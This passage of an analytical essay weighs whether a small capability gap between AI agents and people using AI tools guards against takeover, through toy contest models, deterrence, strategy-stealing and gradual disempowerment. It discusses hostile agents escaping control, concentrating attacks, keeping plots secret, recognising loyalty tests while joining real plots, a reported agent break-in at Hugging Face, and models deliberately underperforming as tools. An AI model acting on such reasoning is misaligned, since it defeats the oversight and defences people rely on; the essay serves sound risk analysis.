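A lead might also vary greatly between skills. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for skills whose results software can check, such as programming and mathematics. An agent could get far ahead in these fields and still be an ordinary negotiator. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a small difference in technical skill between developers could become a large difference in power, for example if one company or government had capabilities vastly superior to everyone else's.

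A company two months ahead of its closest rival can spend about two months on extra safety checks before the rival catches up. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. It proposes a way for several leading laboratories in different countries to slow down together and verify that the others have done so.

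## What the comparison implies for takeover scenarios

The harm a hostile agent could do with a two-month lead depends on how it tries to take over. One agent might try to seize power within days, or many agents might act together. People might also lose control gradually, over several decades, without any AI system planning it. A single agent trying to seize power within days would need an enormous advantage over people with tools, but a gradual loss of control might require hardly any.

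### An illustrative contest

Grace observes that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. She knows of no reason to expect greater intelligence to win out eventually over money, allies, social standing and other advantages.

The following model is only an illustration of how intelligence and other advantages might trade off. Suppose each side's strength is the quality of its decisions multiplied by its resources, such as computers, money and weapons. If the two strengths are A and B, side A wins with probability

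A^k / (A^k + B^k).

The number k describes how reliably the stronger side wins. If k is 0, every contest is a coin toss. If k is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, even if it is only slightly stronger. The last three columns of the table give an agent's chance of beating people with tools.

| Agent's quality compared with people's | Agent's resources compared with people's | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
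|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Equal | 55% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 times | Equal | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 times | One-hundredth | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 50 times | One-hundredth | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 200 times | One-hundredth | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

If two sides have equal resources, a 1.2-fold lead in quality hardly matters when k is 1 but usually decides the contest when k is 10. An agent with a hundredth of its opponent's resources needs 100 times its opponent's quality for an even chance, whatever k is.

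Nobody knows k for a real conflict. Estimating it would require many contests between sides of known strength. Chess provides these, and the Elo formula is this model with k = 1 if a player rated R has a strength of 10^(R/400). But people and AI systems have never fought a war, and there is no agreed unit for the quality of a strategy.

The value of k also depends on how long a contest lasts, so the value for a skirmish can't be assumed to hold for a war. With a 1.2-fold lead and k = 1, the stronger side wins 55% of single rounds. If the contest is decided by who wins most of 101 independent rounds, the stronger side wins about 82% of the time, the same as in a single round with k at about 8.

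Multiplying quality by resources is also a guess, since more of one doesn't always make up for a lack of the other. Better thinking can't replace an agent's missing hands, and a million guards can't fix a security hole that none of them knows about.

### One agent acting quickly

An agent that had just escaped its developer's control would start with a tiny share of the world's computers and no army. In the model, it would need to be hundreds of times better than its opponents to be confident of winning. Grace's objection is strongest here, because an agent might be that much better than unaided people at some tasks, but it probably wouldn't be that much better than people using an AI model of similar ability.

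The agent could try to gain resources before attacking, but this would take time and somebody might notice. It could also choose a contest in which people can't use most of their resources.

#### Attack and defence

Suppose people have to guard 100 computer systems and divide their effort equally, while the agent puts all its effort into attacking one. If the agent has a hundredth of people's total resources, it has as many resources as the people defending that system. Its 1.2-fold lead in quality then gives it a 55% chance of breaking in (with k = 1), instead of the 1% it would have if people used all their resources to defend that system.

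But taking over the world would require more than breaking into one system. If the agent needs to capture ten systems and has a 55% chance each time, its chance of capturing all ten is about 0.25%. People would probably also notice the first few attempts and move their defences.

Barak and Edelman note that societies have traditionally dealt with bad actors by preventing harm (for example, with locks), deterring it with punishment, or bringing people up not to want to cause it. AI safety research has mostly concentrated on the AI version of upbringing, on the assumption that very powerful systems would defeat locks and ignore threats. Barak and Edelman aren't convinced of this. They suggest that AI tools could help people write much more software that is formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet its specification.

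Formal verification of software would be particularly useful against an agent that can choose where to attack. One proof protects every copy of a program, so defenders don't have to divide their effort between copies. It would also protect them from human criminals, which makes the work worthwhile even if no AI ever turns hostile. However, a proof covers only what is in the specification. It won't stop an employee from giving away a password, and it won't protect anyone who hasn't installed the program.

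#### Defenders who adopt tools late

An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a hospital may need years to approve, buy and install it. If AI efficiency doubles every four months and the hospital's tools are a year old, the attacker's tools are eight times as efficient. The hospital then wins one contest in nine, assuming the two sides are otherwise equal and k is 1.

In this example, the hospital could buy equal tools but hasn't, so the gap is still large. Grace's objection holds only if people use current tools, and the people responsible for water, electricity and hospitals may be among the slowest to do so. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company already had a language model sorting its security alerts, which probably put it well ahead of the average hospital.

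#### What the agent has to lose

Even an agent that could take over might prefer not to try. Grace says that controlling the universe would help her find romance, but taking it over would be so difficult and require so many resources that it isn't worth considering. She accepts that takeover would be easier for an AI system, but asks how much easier it would have to be before it became the best way to achieve an ordinary goal.

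Suppose an agent values victory at 100, continuing its work at 60, and being shut down after a failed attack at 0. Attacking makes sense only if the agent's chance of winning is above 60%. With equal resources, this requires a 1.5-fold lead in quality if k = 1, but a lead of only about 4% if k = 10.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, argue that deterrence needs some balance of power. States mostly don't destroy each other, partly because each fears what the other could do to it. A vastly more powerful AI would have much less to fear from people. This is a good objection to relying on deterrence against a radically superior agent, but it also implies that deterrence could work if non-agentic tools keep the power gap between people and AI agents small.

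Deterrence also fails if the agent has little to lose. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might exist in hostile conditions, where people keep destroying them, replacing them with better ones and taking the products of their work. If carrying on is worth 1 to an agent and a successful attack is worth 100, a 1.2% chance of success is worth taking. The model gives about that chance to an agent with a 1.2-fold lead and a hundredth of the resources. People could make an attack less attractive by strengthening their defences or by giving agents a better alternative.

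### Many agents acting together

If 100 agents each made an independent attempt with a 1.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would respond to the early failures. But many agents could join forces. If agents were already doing much of the world's work, they might have roughly as many resources as the people opposing them, and a small lead in quality could then be decisive. A small gap therefore protects people much less against many agents than against one. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the agents were all on the same side.

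#### Soldiers and coups

The published reply to Grace's essay argues that as AI systems become more capable, one will eventually be able to take over. A commenter compared this to predicting that one soldier will eventually rule the world because weapons keep improving. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern soldier is far more dangerous than any of them was. Yet no single soldier can take over even a small city, because others have modern weapons too.

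Soldiers sometimes overthrow governments, but they need many other soldiers to join them. Most soldiers don't want to, and plotters risk being reported whenever they approach someone. Plotters also have to trust one another, even though people willing to break their promises to the government might break their promises to fellow plotters too.

AI agents might find it easier than humans to keep a plot secret. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to a person. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.004%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 99%. For real copies, the chance would be in between, because they have different jobs and see different information.

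People could also use the similarity between copies of an agent, by inviting one copy to join a fake plot and seeing whether it reports the invitation. If it does, the other copies probably would as well. But an agent that recognised the test could report the fake plot and still join a real one.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves without human help, and OpenAI's staff didn't stop them even though they had seen agents' messages weeks earlier.

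The commenter added that it is unclear whether making AI systems more cooperative would make people safer. A cooperative system might be more willing to help people, but also more willing to help other AI systems against them.

#### When some agents are loyal

Loyal agents could help people restrain disloyal ones. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model of this, which I illustrate here with made-up figures. Suppose each AI has a 70% chance of sharing people's goals. If a single AI ends up in charge, people have a 70% chance of a good future and a 30% chance of losing everything. If a thousand AI systems end up sharing power and bargain peacefully, about 700 of them will be loyal, and people can expect to keep about 70% of the world's resources. Most people would much rather have 70% for certain than take a 30% risk of losing everything.

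Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons why many agents might not be safer than one. The agents might fight instead of bargaining. The disloyal ones might be able to destroy humanity easily, even if outnumbered. Making an AI loyal might make it less capable, and so weaken its bargaining position. The model also assumes that the agents' loyalties are independent. A thousand copies of one AI could all be loyal or all disloyal, which would be the same gamble as relying on a single agent.

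#### Copying the other side's strategy

In some two-player games, the second player provably has no guaranteed winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make a harmless extra move and then use it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies a looser version of this idea to competition with AI.

Suppose hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, people could divide themselves into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and people would together keep 99% of the influence.

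This works only if, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similar-sized group of people has a strategy that gains about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it. For example, if the AI makes money by trading shares, people can have their own AI make the same trades and put the profits in their account.

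Both sides use agents in that example. A person who approved every step couldn't copy a trade that lasts a few millionths of a second. So the argument supports the case for people with loyal, directed agents more than the case for people with non-agentic machines.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason from. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and worries most that people might not be able to build AI systems that share their goals. Building a more intelligent AI would then help the hostile AI but badly hurt people, because they would be creating another opponent.

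Other problems arise because people have bodies and minds that an opponent can attack:

- An AI can threaten to release a plague that would kill people but not machines.
- It can try to change what people want, and people may refuse to protect themselves by giving up talking to one another.
- It can spend everything on its future influence, while people also want to enjoy the present. If the AI invests all of its 1% and people invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total investment.
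- It can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this threat if they care about the world surviving.

Better tools wouldn't remove most of these problems, and the last could arise even if the AI were no more intelligent than its opponents.

In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai argued that people couldn't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that respected its users' mistakes would lose to one that didn't have to. Christiano replied that the user needn't give detailed instructions, such as to start a car company, and could instead ask for money and continued control of the company and its profits. But then the AI decides what to do next, and the user has to trust that they are still in control.

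Another commenter doubted that people would ever be in the 99-to-1 situation. If people had learned to make AI loyal, there would be few hostile systems, unless somebody built them by accident or on purpose. If they hadn't, the commenter expected hostile systems to end up with most of the resources. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the fact that people now have all the power, so if they don't want to give it up, they can lose it only by making a mistake.

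That is reassuring if people would recognise the mistake, but each step towards losing power might look sensible at the time. A company that gives its agents more authority because its rivals have done so may be making the best decision it can. If every company does the same, people as a whole could still lose control.

Christiano also notes that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. This is probably a better plan for people with slow tools. A government can cut off the electricity to an agent's servers without being able to trade as fast as the agent, but it has to find the servers and act before the agent moves.

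#### Tools that help the other side

Every defence that uses AI depends on that AI working as intended. The defender's tool might come from the same model as the hostile agent, or have the same faults. Cappelen and colleagues cite research in which leading models deliberately performed below their ability. If a model did this when people used it as a tool, but worked at full ability as an agent, a comparison meant to give both sides equal tools would leave the human side with a weaker one, and no one would have measured the difference.

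People could protect themselves against a disloyal AI adviser by consulting models from several developers. If the other models were a few months behind, they would be slightly less capable, but using them would still be much better than relying on a disloyal model. This protection would be weaker if all the developers trained their models in similar ways and the models picked up similar faults.

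### Harder objectives and better defences

The reply to Grace's essay concedes that AI systems only slightly more capable than people might not be dangerous. But it argues that this is little comfort, because people want to do very difficult things, such as preventing all diseases, and will keep building more capable systems until they can.

Competition also makes objectives harder to achieve. In the reply's example, a political party uses AI to place its advertisements and needs a better AI once its opponents do the same. If this continues, people will eventually ask AI to do things harder than overpowering humanity, and a system that can do them will also be capable of a takeover.

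A small gap today therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap later. But the soldier comparison suggests that the ability needed to overpower humanity rises too, because the same advances give people better tools and more experience of controlling AI. One of the reply's authors agreed that the reply hadn't dealt with this point well. He still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it, and thought a lot depended on whether people could use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check.

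Whether AI could overpower humanity depends partly on how fast its ability grows relative to the ability it would need, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that overpowering humanity today would take eight times the ability of the best AI. If AI's ability doubles every year and the ability needed doubles every 18 months, AI catches up after nine years. If both double every year, AI never catches up. Giving people access to every new model would help them improve their defences faster, but some improvements, such as replacing old equipment in power stations, may depend on how fast people can build things.

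Developers would presumably not release a system they knew to be disastrous, but according to the reply, they might have no useful warning, because methods for controlling AI might work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. Grace's picture of a slow loss of control is more hopeful, because slow failures give people a chance to learn from them.

The total risk also depends on whether the danger declines over time. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, the total risk is only about 14%, however long humanity lasts. A small gap can therefore be useful even if people never eliminate the risk, as long as they use the time it gives them to keep reducing it.

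### Losing control by degrees

A calculation illustrates Grace's point that a smaller gap makes a loss of control slower and easier to counter. Suppose companies run by agents produce 1% of an economy's output and companies run by people with tools produce the rest. If the ratio of agent-run to human-run output rises by 2% a year, agent-run companies will produce half of the output in about 230 years. If it rises by 20% a year, they will do so in about 25 years.

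A subsidy that made human-run companies grow 3% faster would reverse the smaller advantage of 2%, but would delay the effect of the larger one by only about five years. This is good support for Grace, as long as people introduce the subsidy and keep it. A country that did so alone might lose business to countries that didn't, and voters might object to paying more for the same goods. If nobody acts, even the 2% advantage eventually leads to an economy run mostly by agents.

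*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a long series of small advances in AI could permanently end people's influence over the economy and other important parts of society, even without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so they have a reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines did the work and the fighting, a government could ignore its citizens with much less harm to itself.

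#### When the gap that matters is between people

A small gap between agents and people with tools doesn't protect everybody's job. If one accountant with good tools can do the work of ten, and the amount of accounting stays the same, nine lose their jobs even if no agent ever replaces the tenth. Giving all ten the same tools wouldn't save those jobs, because it wouldn't create more work.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a possible catastrophe in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and takes over people's jobs, until people can no longer afford what they need to survive. No single agent or event causes this, so making each AI system safe wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Much of the response, such as making sure people had food and housing, would have to come after companies had adopted AI.

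*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like these and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people were still better at a large share of jobs, the process could stop partway. But many people could lose much of their bargaining power even if machines didn't surpass everyone at everything.

#### Owning everything but deciding little

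People might also keep legal ownership of the economy but find it increasingly hard to get what they want from it. One commenter discussing the reply to Grace wasn't sure this would be worse than the present. Large corporations and governments already outwit people sometimes, and clever marketing persuades them to buy things that turn out to be useless. But most people are far better off than they would have been in the Stone Age.

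A company that tries a bit harder to increase its sales usually makes a better product, but a company with a superhuman ability to persuade might sell more by manipulating its customers. Other AI tools could warn people about misleading advertisements or give them honest reviews. Nobody knows whether such protection would keep up with the manipulation, so equal access to tools is important in this scenario too, even though it doesn't resemble a battle.

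Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI systems in control would leave people in permanent poverty. If competition for resources led the systems to reduce people to bare subsistence, it would probably also lead them to drive people extinct. But that reasoning applies less well to a society where people own the machines and a few owners have nearly all the wealth.

### Catastrophe without agents

A person can provide the goals and strategy while a non-agentic machine provides the technical skill. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning the attack. A tool that was excellent at hacking, weapons design and propaganda could similarly help a government or a small group do great harm.

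If Grace is right that people with tools can do nearly everything an agent can, tools that would help people defend themselves against a hostile agent could also make some of those people about as dangerous as the agent.

Suppose 10 million people have access to a tool, and one in a million of them wants to cause a mass disaster. If the tool raises each of these ten people's chance of success from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. Restricting the tool to a few trusted organisations would reduce this risk, but everybody else would then face AI agents without it. Developers can partly avoid this trade-off by releasing a model that refuses dangerous requests, but Hugging Face's staff found that such refusals can also hinder defenders.

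The actual increase in a person's chance of success may be much smaller. Mid-2025 language models didn't noticeably help the novices in the biology laboratory, though later models are more capable and an expert might benefit more.

In some ways, people who misuse tools are also easier to stop than agents. They have to communicate, buy equipment and direct the machine, which gives the police evidence to find. One person can direct only a limited number of tools at a time. But this sort of catastrophe doesn't require an advanced agent, so it could come sooner.

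### *AI as Normal Technology*

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that competes with people. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They use the title phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it.

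Narayanan and Kapoor's position has a lot in common with Grace's. They think people owe their power mainly to technology, and so compare AI with people who can use it. They also argue that people can control AI without approving every action, in many ways, such as by auditing and monitoring it. Many AI systems controlled in these ways would be directed agents, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about control even if people who chose every step themselves fell far behind AI agents.

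Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be slow because a new method must first be turned into products, and people must then start using them. Institutions and regulations can delay the use of AI in safety-critical work for decades. This would slow any handover of control to AI, which is reassuring. But the hospital in the earlier example would also keep using old tools, while attackers, who don't need a regulator's permission, used new ones.

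Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main response to catastrophic risks. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures based on a fear of uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse. For example, a rule that let only a few companies have advanced AI could prevent some misuse but would leave everyone else dependent on those companies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is important for more diffuse risks, which presumably include some kinds of gradual disempowerment.

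Critics mostly object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. That criticism is fair, because a feedback loop can start slowly and speed up later. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the systems Narayanan and Kapoor allow for would think so much like people that they would be AGI or close to it, even if they only answered questions.

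The two sides are closer on what to do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It also suggests that their policy advice may be correct for the opposite reason: because AI isn't normal, it is especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their means of attack.
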